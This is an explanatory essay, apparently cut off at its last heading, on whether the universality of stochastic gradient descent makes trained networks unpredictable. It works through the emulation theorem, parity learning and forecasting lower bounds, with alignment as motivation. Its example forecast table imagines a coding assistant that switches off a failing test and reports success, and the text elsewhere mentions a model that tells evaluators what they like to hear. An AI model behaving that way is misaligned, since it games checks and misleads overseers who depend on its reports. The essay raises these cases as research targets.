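# Does the universality of gradient descent make trained models unpredictable?

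## What the argument claims, and what a forecast of training must specify

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, image generators and most other current AI systems. Engineers choose a network, a set of examples and a way of scoring mistakes, and SGD then adjusts the network in small steps until the score is good. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows, so people usually test the finished network to find out what they are.

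Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on a suitably constructed network can match the accuracy of any efficient learning procedure. This property is called universality. If SGD can do whatever any efficient learner does, then forecasting the result of training looks as hard as forecasting what an arbitrary program will do, and for some programs nobody knows a better way to do that than to run them.

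### Weights, loss and one step of SGD

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total (replacing negative totals with zero, for instance) and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, and a large model has billions of them. The *initialisation* is the network's wiring and weights before training starts. Wolfram points out in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that repeated training yields a different network every time. One reason is that engineers usually draw the starting weights at random.

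The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. SGD takes one example (or a small batch), works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss on it, and moves every weight a short way in that direction. In symbols, with $w$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

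The simplest useful case is a single unit with two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs. The first training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 1. The unit outputs 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, which is off by 0.9, so the loss, here the squared error, is 0.81. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two weights are 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 1 = −1.8 and 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 2 = −3.6. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.59 and −0.02. The output on the same example is then 0.55, and the loss is about 0.20.

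Suppose a second example has inputs 1 and 0 and the correct answer 0. After one more update, the weights are 0.531 and −0.02. If SGD had processed the two examples in the opposite order, the weights would be 0.545 and −0.01. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the exact result depends on the whole training history.

In this toy case, though, we can work out where training ends without knowing its history. If SGD keeps alternating between the two examples, the weights settle at 0 and 0.5, the only pair that gets both answers right, and we can find that pair by solving two equations. The result is a *forecast*, a statement about the trained model made without carrying out the training run. Solving the equations is a *shortcut* because it takes much less computation than the run.

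Large networks have no such equations, because every layer's output is the next layer's input and the weights interact. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that the network, the data, the loss and the update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. Anyone who fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples and the details of the arithmetic can in principle recompute the run, so randomness isn't the main obstacle. The argument from universality concerns how much computation it takes to know the result.

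A *learner* is any procedure that takes labelled examples and then labels new inputs. It is *efficient* if the time, memory and number of examples it uses grow at most polynomially with the input size *n*, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For an input of 100 bits, a procedure that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A learner that takes *n*²⁰ steps also counts as efficient, although it would be too slow to run on any problem of interest.

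### The argument in four steps

1. SGD can emulate any efficient learner. Given the learner, one can build a network whose weight updates, during training, carry out the learner's own steps.
2. For some efficient learners, nobody can get the result substantially faster than by running them.
3. So there are SGD training runs whose results nobody can forecast without doing about as much work as the run itself.
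4. So trained models are unpredictable before training.

A deliberately silly learner shows how the first three steps fit together. It takes its first training example, *n* bits long, and puts it through a scrambling function of the kind that protects stored passwords. It scrambles the result again, and so on, *n*³ times in all. If the last bit of the final string is 1, the learner answers "yes" to every future question, and otherwise "no". It learns nothing useful, but it is efficient, and there is no known way to get that last bit except to do the scrambling in sequence. By step 1, someone could build a network that does the scrambling through its weight updates. A cheap forecast of the trained network's answers would then be a cheap way to the last bit, which is what step 2 rules out. (Whether "no known way" can become "no way" is a separate matter, and affects how firm step 3 is.)

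Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Step 3 is that *some* training runs resist forecasting, and the evidence for it is a network built for that purpose. Step 4 is about trained models in general, including the ones companies train. The two-weight unit above is also a trained model, and it can be forecast with two equations. Reaching step 4 requires showing that ordinary training runs share whatever makes the scrambling network resist forecasting, and universality alone doesn't show that. There is also some evidence that they don't. *On the Non-Universality of Deep Learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adsera, 2022) proves limits on what noisy gradient descent, a close relative of SGD, can efficiently learn with many standard architectures and initialisations.

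The four steps are reconstructed from several sources, none of which contains the whole argument. Step 1 comes from Abbe and Sandon, who conclude in their introduction that anyone who wants to prove that deep learning cannot learn something must first add further constraints. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, comes closer to step 4. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent in an environment is, in general, to run it in that environment. But the essay reasons from ecology and neuroscience, not from the universality of SGD. It is also mainly about an agent that already exists, so the run it says nobody can skip is the agent's deployment, whereas the four steps concern training. Wolfram relies on the same idea as the essay, that some processes allow no shortcut, and concludes that there will be no traditional "general science" of machine learning.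 The five objections to a theory of deep learning that Simon and colleagues answer do not include universality.

### Why it matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, observe that most current methods are indirect. Developers choose or adjust the training data and rely on training to produce the right behaviour from it. But two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and so give different answers on inputs that the data did not cover.

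The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a network that researchers trained to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw perhaps 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it behaved like a lookup table, getting the training pairs right and doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later in the same run, its performance on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly perfect over a few thousand steps. When researchers analyzed the weights, they found that the network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. This method and the lookup table fit the training pairs equally well, so someone who correctly forecast the error on those pairs would still not have known which of the two the network would end up with.

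For a more capable system, the two candidates might be "report what is true" and "report what the evaluators like to hear". If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, the data cannot distinguish between these. If a theory could predict which one a given training set would produce, developers could change the data before training an unwanted model. Nobody has such a safety tool now. Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, counted a mathematical theory of learning as a possible part of the alignment toolkit and put most hope in singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of the loss to the solutions that learning tends to reach. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* disputes that theory but agrees that understanding why networks learn some solutions rather than others would help people predict them, which would be very useful for alignment.

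According to the four-step argument, there can be no such tool, or at least none that takes less work than training the model and looking. If that were right, it would be a reason to move effort elsewhere. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a broader objection, for which they cite Hendrycks and Yampolskiy: understanding how data shape a model may be intractable, so the work should go into guardrails and policy. They reply that researchers have already found rich, interpretable structure inside large language models, though they grant that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. This reply helps only partly here. Finding structure in a finished model is evidence that the model can be at least partly understood, but a forecast has to be made before the training run.

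### Four things to fix before asking whether a model is predictable

"Can anyone predict the trained model?" has no answer as it stands. It becomes a definite question once four things are settled.

A forecast of training must specify four things. The first is the quantity to be predicted: a particular weight, the answer to a particular input, an average over many inputs, or the presence of some habit. The second is the range of networks and data that the method has to cover. A method that must work in the *worst case*, for every network anyone could construct, has to handle the scrambling network, but a method for language models of one design, trained on *natural data* such as ordinary text, does not. The third is the error allowed, including how often the forecast may be completely wrong. The fourth is the computing budget. A forecast that takes as much computing as the training run saves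 nothing, but one made from a few small pilot models using 1% as much would be a real shortcut.

Suppose a company is about to spend three months training a coding assistant, and three people offer forecasts of that one run.

| | Exact weights | Average error | Bad behaviour in a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Every weight at the end of training | Share of 10,000 unseen programming tasks that the model gets wrong | Whether the model, on a live server with a failing test, switches the test off and reports success in more than 1 case in 1,000 |
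| Range | This network, these starting weights, this order of examples | Networks of this design, at several sizes, on similar code | Networks of this design, whatever the random start |
| Error allowed | None | Two percentage points | A yes or no, wrong at most 1 time in 20 |
| Budget | 1% of the run | 1% of the run | 1% of the run |

Forecasting the weights is hardest. Swapping two examples was enough to change the result for a single unit, and this forecast involves billions of weights and an enormous number of updates. A forecast of the average error can ignore almost all of that detail, provided the individual differences largely cancel. Simon and colleagues aim to forecast coarse statistics of training like this one, and they say a useful theory has to leave detail out.

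Alignment needs the third forecast, which neither of the other two provides. A good forecast of average error reveals little about whether a model has the habit of switching off tests, since it can solve 95% of the tasks either way. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, makes this objection to the theory they propose, arguing that it offers no hope of telling which algorithm a particular network has learned. Yet the third forecast asks for far less than the first, only a single yes or no. A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* compared this to predicting AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody can say which moves it will make without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can say that it will win. Even with a perfect forecast of the weights, somebody would still have to run the model in the new situation, or work out from the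 weights what it would do there, to answer the third question.

All three people have to commit to their forecasts before the run. When Hoogland's essay appeared in 2023, Ege Erdil commented that theories of deep learning had mostly explained properties people had already observed, and that such explanations are easy to produce. Such an explanation may be correct, but it isn't evidence that anyone can forecast training.

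Left without its four specifications, the conclusion that trained models are unpredictable could be true of the first column of the table and false of the second. Deciding how much of it survives takes seven checks:

1. What the emulation theorem says: which networks and starting weights it covers, and in what sense SGD matches the other learner.
2. How much a forecast must cost if the theorem holds, and whether that lower bound rests on a proof or on a conjecture.
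3. Whether the training data can play the part of a computer program, and what that would do to forecasts.
4. Whether two well-known comparisons add anything: Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide what arbitrary programs compute, and computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes allow no shortcut.
5. Whether ordinary networks and natural data resemble the constructions in the proofs.
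6. How exact a forecast has to be for the purpose at hand.
7. Whether anyone can forecast the behaviour that a model will learn, as opposed to its average error.

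## Reading the theorem that SGD can emulate any efficient learner

Step 1 of the argument rests on the theorem that SGD can emulate any efficient learner. Abbe and Sandon proved only that a designer with a particular learner in mind can build a network on which SGD emulates it. The one-line version leaves out who chooses the network, so it can also be read as a claim that large networks in general have this ability, including the ones companies train.

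### What the theorem covers

A hidden function, drawn at random from a known collection, labels every string of *n* bits 0 or 1. A learner sees random strings with their labels, then labels a new string. Its accuracy, α, is the probability that this label is correct, taken over the random choice of function and strings and any random choices the learner makes. A *function distribution* is the collection together with the probability of each function and each string.

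*Parities* are the standard test case. The label of a string is 1 if an odd number of the bits at a secret set of positions are 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the set is positions 1 and 3, the string 110 has the label 1 and the string 101 has the label 0. The learner can be designed for parities, but it isn't given the secret positions.

In words, the theorem is this:

> If some efficient learner reaches accuracy α on a function distribution, then there is a polynomial-size network that SGD trains to accuracy α − o(1) on that distribution in polynomially many steps.

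The o(1) is a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The theorem puts no figure on it for any particular *n*.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. The designer sees the function distribution and the learner first, and builds the network afterwards. What the designer does not see is the hidden function. Without that condition the theorem would be trivial, since the designer could simply set the weights to compute the function before training began. Researchers already knew that a polynomial-size network can represent anything a computer can work out in polynomial time. The open question was whether SGD could get to suitable weights. (Finding the weights that fit the examples best is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.)

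In the theorem, SGD processes one example at a time and uses each draw only once. Each example also includes two extra random bits, because some learners use randomness and a network can't generate its own.

Matching a learner's accuracy is weaker than matching its answers. Two learners can each be right 90% of the time and still disagree on 20% of inputs. An argument about forecasting needs the answers to match. *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon's shorter version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives this stronger result. For any efficient procedure that reads a sequence of labelled examples and a new input and returns one bit, there is a network that returns the same bit with high probability after training on the same examples, whatever they are.

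The result doesn't depend on infinitely precise arithmetic either. In a second theorem, Abbe and Sandon allow an error of up to 1/(*n*²*t*) in every weight at every step, where *t* is the number of examples, and SGD still reaches α − o(1). But the guarantee is for large *n*, and the proof assumes *n* above 2⁶⁷ × 3⁶, or about 10²³ bits per input.

### One network for every learner within a budget

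So far each learner gets its own network, but Abbe and Sandon also describe a single network for all learners that use at most *n*ᶜ examples and at most *n*ᶜ steps of computing per example, for some power *c* chosen in advance. This network emulates a learner that trains every program of up to log log *n* bits side by side on *n*ᶜ examples, tests them on *n*ᶜ more, and keeps whichever labelled the test examples best. Any program that exceeds the limits on an example forfeits that example. The network's designer needs to know only that some learner can handle the function distribution within the limits.

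In the limit, this is close to "one network can learn anything", but the cap on program length, log log *n*, grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and inputs a million bits long, the list stops at programs of four bits. A ten-bit program is included only when *n* reaches 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. The designer could use a longer list, since there are fewer than 2*n* programs of up to log *n* bits, but a learner that takes 10,000 bits to write down would still be left out until *n* reached 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The mathematical result only needs each learner to be included eventually. At any size that someone could build, the network made for one chosen learner is more relevant.

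### How the network computes and remembers

A learner has to perform computations and store what it has learned. Both are difficult in a network trained by SGD, because any update can alter any weight. Abbe and Sandon avoid this problem with an unusual activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. Their function returns 2 for every sum above 1.5 and −2 for every sum below −1.5. Between −1 and 1 it returns the cube of the sum, and smooth curves join the pieces.

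The flat stretches keep training from changing the computing part. If a unit's total is 2, a tiny change in one of its weights leaves its output at 2, so the loss has no slope there and SGD doesn't change the weight. The designer therefore builds logic gates whose totals always land on a flat stretch. Let 2 stand for true and −2 for false. An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, giving a total of 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. An OR gate adds 2 instead of subtracting it, and a NOT gate multiplies its input by −1. Every efficient computation can be built from polynomially many gates like these.

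Memory, on the other hand, has to change. Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight, positive for 0 and negative for 1. The weight affects the network's output along a path of further units, and the computing part opens or closes that path by means of a *control vertex*, which is just a unit with this job. When the control vertex outputs 2, it cancels the signal on the path exactly. The next unit then has a total of 0, where the cube is flat, so SGD changes nothing. When the control vertex outputs 0, the path is open. If the network now gives a wrong answer, SGD pushes on every weight along the path, and the designer has picked the step size so that each push is exactly twice the weight, in the opposite direction:

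$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 2w = -w$$

The sign flips, and with it the bit. (Each memory weight really has two such paths, one for steps on which the network outputs 1 and one for steps on which it outputs −1.)

This works only when the network is wrong, because after a correct answer the loss is at its minimum, all the slopes are zero, and nothing can flip. A second difficulty is that the control vertices must be in position before the label has any effect, because SGD uses the label only after the network has answered.

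A random guess solves both problems. During the learning phase, the network uses one of the extra random bits as a guess at the label, prepares to record the example with that label, and outputs the *opposite* label. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, and SGD writes the example into memory with its correct label. Otherwise the output is right, and the memory doesn't change. About half the data goes unrecorded, so the network needs roughly twice as many examples as the original learner. Once it has recorded enough, it stops guessing and gives the answers the learner would give.

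The network guesses by flipping a coin that is independent of the example, so the half of the examples it learns from has the same mix as the whole. If it always guessed 1, it would learn only from examples labeled 1, and we couldn't predict what an arbitrary learner would do with such a lopsided sample.

The constructed network is enormous. Every open path adds a little to the network's output, and the contributions must total exactly 1 or −1. The designer therefore adds filler memory and opens some of it on each step to make up the total. Repeated cubing makes each contribution so small that at least 10⁷⁹ paths have to be open at once. Abbe and Sandon point this out, and note that an activation function with an exponent of 11/9 instead of 3 would reduce the minimum to around 1,000.

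Noise requires a different kind of memory, because repeated flipping would magnify small errors. In the noise-tolerant network, SGD writes to each memory unit only once. During learning the network always outputs ½, which is wrong for either label, so every example changes the weights. The weights on the open path double, and they also change sign if the label is −1. There is one memory unit for each combination of step, input position and bit value, or 40,000 for 200 examples of 100 bits. SGD only records the examples, and the gates run all of the learner's computation later, when a new input arrives. Anyone who has the data can therefore easily forecast the final weights, even if the network's answers are not easy to forecast.

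### Learning a parity, on 3 bits and on *n*

Abbe and Sandon use parities to show how the parts work together. If two strings are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, the label of their sum is the sum of their labels. The learner memorises examples until it can write every possible string as a sum of memorised ones. It can then work out any string's label by adding the memorised labels in the same way.

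Take *n* = 3, with the secret set again positions 1 and 3. A run might go like this:

| Step | Input | True label | Sum of stored strings? | Random guess | Output | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 | No | 1 | 0, wrong | Stores 110 with label 1 |
| 2 | 011 | 1 | No | 0 | 1, right | None |
| 3 | 101 | 0 | No | 0 | 1, wrong | Stores 101 with label 0 |
| 4 | 011 | 1 | Yes, 110 + 101 | Not needed | 1 + 0 = 1, right | None |
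| 5 | 001 | 1 | No | 1 | 0, wrong | Stores 001 with label 1 |
| 6 | 111 | 0 | Yes, 110 + 001 | Not needed | 1 + 1 = 0, right | None |

The string 011 appears twice. At step 2 the network guesses its label wrong and learns nothing from it. By step 4 the two stored examples already determine its label, so the network no longer needs it. After step 5 the memory holds three equations in three unknowns. The string 001 has the label 1, so position 3 is in the secret set. The string 101 has the label 0, so position 1 must also be in the set, and 110 then rules out position 2. The network never stores the secret set itself, but does an equivalent calculation for each new input.

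The network needs 12 bits of memory to store three 3-bit strings with a 1-bit label each, plus 2 bits to count how many it has stored. For strings of *n* bits, it needs *n*(*n* + 1) bits plus a counter of about log₂(*n* + 1) bits. It needs about 2*n* examples, because it stores roughly every other new one. The exact average is slightly higher, since some late examples are sums of earlier ones. It is about 9 for *n* = 3, so the run in the table was lucky, and about 203 for *n* = 100. With 100-bit strings, about 10,100 bits of memory and 200 examples are enough to pick out one parity from 2¹⁰⁰.

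Apart from constant factors, that memory is close to the minimum possible. Abbe and Sandon combine their result with a bound Ran Raz proved in 2016 to conclude that a network with far fewer than *n*²/log *n* weights cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples, even though a much smaller network can represent any single parity.

### Why averaging over many examples destroys the signal

The parity network depends on SGD handling examples one at a time. *Full-batch* gradient descent instead averages the gradient over all the examples before each step. It fails to learn parities, at least if there is a little noise, even though the average is a more accurate guide to which way is downhill than the gradient from a single example.

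Abbe and Sandon explain this with a quantity called *cross-predictability*. Write the labels as 1 and −1. Draw two functions, *F* and *F*′, independently from the function distribution, and ask how strongly they agree on a random input *X*:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_X\,F(X)\,F'(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

The inner average is the share of inputs on which the two functions agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If the distribution always produces the same function, CP is 1. For parities on *n* bits, CP is only 2⁻ⁿ. On 3 bits, for example, the parity of position 1 and the parity of positions 1 and 3 agree when the third bit is 0 and disagree when it is 1, so their inner average is zero. The inner average is zero for any two different parities, so only a function paired with itself contributes to CP. There are eight possible secret sets, counting the empty one, so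 two random draws match one time in eight and CP is 1/8.

Low cross-predictability means that whatever function a network currently computes, the hidden function almost certainly has next to no correlation with it. The average gradient is then nearly the same as it would be if the labels were coin tosses, and a small amount of noise covers the difference. Abbe and Sandon turn this into a bound. Let each step average over *m* fresh examples and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight. Then

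$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{JF}}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}$$

JF, the *junk flow*, measures how far the gradients would push the weights over the whole run if the labels were random. It is at most the step size times the number of steps, times the square root of the number of weights, times a cap on the size of each slope. With *m* = 1, the bound's last factor is at least 1, which makes the bound useless. It has to be useless in this case because SGD on single examples does learn parities. With *m* very large, only CP is left in the bracket.

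A sharper theorem covers parities. Full-batch descent on a polynomial-size network fails to reach accuracy ½ + 2^(−n/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the step size and slopes are at most 2^(n/10), and the noise has variance at least 2^(−n/10). For *n* = 100, 2^(n/10) is 1,024, so with fewer than 1,024 steps and noise with a standard deviation of at least 1/32, the accuracy stays below 50.1%. The theorem holds from some unstated *n* onwards, so it may not cover *n* = 100. Even if it does, 1,024 steps isn't many.

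The bound behind it, where the power ¼ improves to ½, better shows how strong the result is at this size. Suppose a network with a million weights takes a million steps of size 0.1, with slopes of at most 1 and noise of 0.001. The junk flow is then at most 10⁸. Dividing by the noise gives 10¹¹, and multiplying by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives about 0.00009. Accuracy is therefore at most 50.01%, on a problem that the specially built network solves with about 200 examples.

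Full-batch descent fails here because it averages over all the examples. The problem itself is not hard, since solving the equations directly works with noise this small on the labels. But each equation comes from an individual example, and the average retains almost no information about any one of them. Full-batch descent can learn the parity if the number of positions in the secret set, *k*, stays constant as *n* grows. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 3, for example, there are only 161,700 possible sets, and a designer can give the network a unit for each.

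*Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2023), the journal version, shows that SGD on single examples also stops being universal once the noise on the starting weights and the gradients is large enough. The earlier version shows that learning parities also depends on how many weights each step may change. Updating a number of weights proportional to *n* is enough, but updating many fewer than *n*/log *n* is not.

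### Batch size against numerical precision

Most training falls between these extremes, with batches of more than one example but far fewer than all of them. Abbe, Kamath, Sandon and colleagues (2021) analyzed this middle range in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. The outcome depends on the batch size *b* relative to the precision ρ. The computer rounds every slope to a multiple of ρ on a scale from −1 to 1.

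- If *b*ρ < 1/8, SGD can emulate any learner that works from examples.
- If *b*ρ² is larger than a constant times log(*Tp*/δ), where *T* is the number of steps, *p* the number of weights and δ the loss of accuracy allowed, SGD can do no more than a *statistical query* learner. That is a learner which never sees an example and only receives averages over the whole distribution, each with some error. No such learner can learn parities efficiently.

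A small batch shows the reason for the first condition. Suppose we want to know what share of four examples have a 1 in the first position. The true answer is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the reading is 0.58 and the error is known to be below 0.125, the answer must be 0.5, so we can recover the exact count from the average, which is two. With larger errors, some readings would fit more than one count.

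The network can recover a whole example from exact counts. It counts how many examples in the batch begin with a certain string of bits, starting with the empty string. If several do, it lengthens the string by one bit, choosing 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts, and tries again on a new batch. If none do, it tries again. Once exactly one example matches, the remaining averages give the rest of its bits. Abbe and colleagues prove that the result is a fair draw from the distribution and that the process takes *n* batches on average, up to a constant factor. The network can then proceed as if it had been getting single examples all along.

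The precision this calls for grows slowly with the batch:

| Batch size | Rounding must be finer than | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 256 | 1/2,048 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/8,000,000 | 23 |

The same condition applies to full-batch descent on a fixed set of *m* examples, with *m* in place of *b*, so both SGD and full-batch descent are universal if the arithmetic is precise enough. The negative results of 2020 hold because the noise in them is large compared with what one example contributes to the average.

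Abbe and colleagues remark that real training often uses only a few bits of precision, which gives the second condition some practical relevance. But there is a wide gap between the two conditions. With 8 bits, ρ is 1/256, and universality holds for batches of up to 31 examples. For a run of a million steps on a billion weights, with δ at 1%, the proven limit starts at around 2.6 million examples per batch, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For batch sizes between 31 and that figure, nobody has proved whether universality or the limit applies.

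At any batch size, SGD on a suitable network can emulate every efficient statistical query learner. One such learner ignores its data and only scrambles a fixed string, so even with large batches, some forecasts still take a lot of computation.

### "Some network" and "the networks people train"

The theorem is that, for any given efficient learner, there is a network that SGD trains to emulate it. The usual mistake is to conclude that the networks people train do this. It tends to happen when the theorem is shortened to "SGD can emulate any learner" and then to "neural networks can emulate any learner", which leaves out the network's designer. A reader can catch the mistake by asking who chose the starting weights and what they knew at the time. The theorem applies if someone chose the weights with a learner in mind, but not if they were generated at random. For random weights, one has to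 look for other results, such as the limits that Abbe and Boix-Adsera proved for standard architectures.

Even careful readers can read a little too much into the theorem. In the meta-review on NeurIPS's page for *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), the reviewer wrote that the result "sheds light, in part, on the empirical success of deep learning". The qualifier "in part" is important, because the theorem only rules out one possible obstacle by proving that nothing in SGD as such prevents efficient learning. The networks whose success needs explaining have ordinary activation functions and random starting weights, and the proof concerns neither.

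Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable", since nobody uses that activation function in practice and they deliberately set the learning rate so high that SGD overshoots. They also think the situation is unlikely to come up, because emulating a learner this way is much less efficient than running it. They sketch how a more normal network might do the same thing. Its memory weights would start balanced at a local maximum of the loss, so that a slight push in either direction would grow over later steps. The network would learn on only a few steps, so that each change had time to settle. If the sketch holds up, the strange activation function and the huge steps simplify the proof but aren't necessary for the result. Someone would still have to design the network so that its weights start at that maximum.

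The construction refutes any blanket claim that deep learning cannot learn some efficiently learnable task, so Abbe and Sandon call for further constraints and suggest looking next at typical architectures and initialisations. They do not conclude that the outcome of training is unpredictable, and their own example gives little support for that conclusion. Anyone who knows the secret set can forecast how the trained parity network will label almost every string, without running any of the training. Someone who doesn't know the set can still forecast that the accuracy will be close to 100%, because the theorem guarantees it. Emulation makes forecasting hard only if the emulated learner is itself hard to forecast, as the scrambling learner seems to be.

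## Working out how much a forecast must cost

Nobody has proved that the scrambling learner has no shortcut, so someone may still find a way to compute its last bit early. For a different learner, there is a proof that any method that always forecasts its answers correctly takes nearly as long as running the learner.

Training a network that emulates a learner can take thousands of times more compute than running the learner itself. Anyone who claims that a forecast must take a lot of compute therefore has to say whether they mean nearly as much as the training run or only as much as running the learner.

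### The forecasting problem

A forecaster gets a network, its starting weights, the step size, an ordered list of labelled examples and a test input. It must output the answer, 0 or 1, that the network would give to the test input after one pass of SGD through the list. This settles three of the four specifications: the quantity is a single answer, the range is every network and every list, and no error is allowed. The remaining question is how small the fourth, the budget, can be.

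Running the training always works. Each step takes one pass forward through the network to get the output and one pass back to get the slopes, so the total cost is roughly the number of examples times the number of weights, times a small constant. If both numbers grow polynomially with *n*, so does the cost. (This assumes that the computer rounds the weights to a fixed number of digits, since exact fractions could get longer with every update.)

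This forecasting problem is decidable, meaning that a program can always find the answer given enough computation. In this version, the forecaster gets the examples one by one, and the run is no longer than the list. The problem can become PSPACE-hard if the forecaster instead gets a short description of an exponentially long run.

### A learner built to contradict its forecaster

The proof uses a learner, the *interpreter*, that treats the inputs of its training examples as the text of a program and stores them. When the test input arrives, the interpreter runs the program on the stored data and the test input, and outputs the result. It has *T* steps in total, where *T* is some polynomial in *n*, and it answers 0 if it runs out.

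Now suppose that someone has a forecaster which is always right about the interpreter and takes far fewer than *T* steps.

1. Write a short program, the *contrarian*, that runs the forecaster on whatever data and test input it receives, and returns the opposite answer.
2. Choose training examples whose inputs spell out the contrarian.
3. Give the interpreter these examples and any test input. It runs the contrarian, which runs the forecaster on the same examples and the same test input.
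4. If the forecaster returns 1, the interpreter answers 0. If the forecaster returns 0, the interpreter answers 1.

The forecaster is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The contrarian can refer to itself without any special trick because its own text is in the data it receives.

Step 3 requires the forecaster to be fast. If it needed more than *T* steps, the interpreter would run out of time and answer 0, and the forecaster could correctly predict that. The argument therefore doesn't rule out slow forecasters, and no correct argument could, because running the interpreter is itself a way of forecasting its answer.

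This is the reasoning behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965: with more time, a computer can solve more problems. In its standard form, the theorem guarantees a problem that some program solves in about *f* log *f* steps and that no program solves in substantially fewer than *f*. The logarithm is the price of running one program inside another. On a Turing machine, the simplified computer that the theorem is about, imitating *f* steps of an arbitrary program takes about *f* log *f* steps. The interpreter has *T* steps, so it can imitate a forecaster that takes about *T*/log *T*. This gives the lower bound:

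$$\text{time for an always-right forecast} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{T}{\log T}$$

For *T* = 10⁹, the base-2 logarithm is about 30, so a forecaster could be at most about 30 times faster than the interpreter, constant factors aside. On models closer to a real computer, where a program can access any memory location directly, the forecaster could be faster by at most a constant factor.

We still have to extend the argument from the interpreter to a network. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD on a suitable network can reproduce a learner's answers exactly, with no random bits and no chance of failure, provided the learner changes its memory only after a wrong answer. The interpreter can meet this condition by answering 0 to every training example while it stores the program, if whoever chooses the data labels every example 1. Every answer is then wrong, so the interpreter can store every input. After training,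 the network gives the interpreter's answer to the test input, so a fast forecaster for the network would also be one for the interpreter.

This conclusion about forecasting and the compute estimates below are derived from Abbe and Sandon's lemma and the hierarchy theorem. They are not published results, and Abbe and Sandon do not draw the conclusion themselves. Neither the lemma nor the theorem depends on a conjecture, so refuting a hardness assumption can't invalidate the forecasting bound. This matters more than it did a year ago. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, who write the blog Computational Complexity (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026), spent much of autumn 2026 reporting on hardness assumptions that AI models had refuted. One of these assumptions was that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps. The new algorithm takes about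 *n*^1.9992. The saving is tiny, but every lower bound that rested on the assumption lost its proof.

For forecasters that toss coins, the bound still depends on an unproved assumption. Such a forecaster might be right with high probability on every case. The interpreter tosses no coins and has no known fast way to work out which answer the forecaster usually gives, so it can't reliably return the opposite. The missing assumption is P = BPP, the conjecture that randomness never saves more than a polynomial factor. Most theorists expect it to be true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed it among the great problems missing from OpenAI's October release of AI-generated proofs, although the release did include the equivalent result for computations with very little memory.

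### What parallel computers could save

The hierarchy bound applies to the number of steps a single processor takes, but a company with many processors may care more about how long it has to wait.

A problem is in the class P if one computer can solve it in polynomial time. It is in the class NC if a polynomial number of processors, working in parallel, can solve it in time that grows no faster than a power of log *n*. For *n* = 1,000,000, the square of log₂ *n* is about 400, so such a method might replace a million steps with a few hundred rounds. A problem is *P-complete* if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it using very little memory. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, and the two classes would be the same.

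Forecasting is P-complete. The standard example of a P-complete problem is evaluating a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates on a given input. Abbe and Sandon's construction replaces each gate with one unit of a network, so a forecaster that can handle every network can evaluate every circuit. This works even with no training examples. Predicting the output of an untrained network is therefore already this hard, and we learn little about training in particular from P-completeness.

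P-completeness also leaves room for faster forecasts. Unless P = NC, nobody can forecast every run in a few hundred parallel rounds, but someone could still use 1,000 processors to get the answer 1,000 times sooner, or find a method that does less work in total. Circuit evaluation is P-complete even though it takes time proportional to the number of gates, which is about as little time as any problem can take.

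Whether P = NC was still an open question in early December 2026, though most theorists think the two classes differ. That autumn's proofs did not settle it. The most prominent in complexity theory, of VP ≠ VNP, concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include P and NC. Other new results, L = BPL and NL = UL, concern classes inside NC.

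### The learner's running time and the cost of training

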